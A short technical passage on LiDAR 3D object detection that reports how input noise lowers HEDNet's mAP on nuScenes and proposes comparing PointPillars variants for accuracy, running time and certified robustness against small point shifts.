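The heavy noise that smoothing needs also reduces detection accuracy. *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (2025) reports that HEDNet's mAP on nuScenes fell from 66.6% at a noise level of 0.01 to 20.4% at 0.10 and 1.0% at 0.15. A detector built to withstand noise still reached 34.2% at 0.10. These levels are in normalized units, so they do not convert directly into the 25 cm that *COMMIT* uses.

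Researchers could test whether a modified detector is worth using by training four versions of PointPillars on the same data: the original, one without offsets and caps, one that also assigns points smoothly to pillars, and one trained on noisy scans for median smoothing. They would compare accuracy on clean scans, running time and the share of cars certified against 1 cm movements. Losing one or two points of mAP might be acceptable if most nearby cars could be certified, but losing ten would probably cause more missed cars in ordinary traffic than the certificate could prevent.
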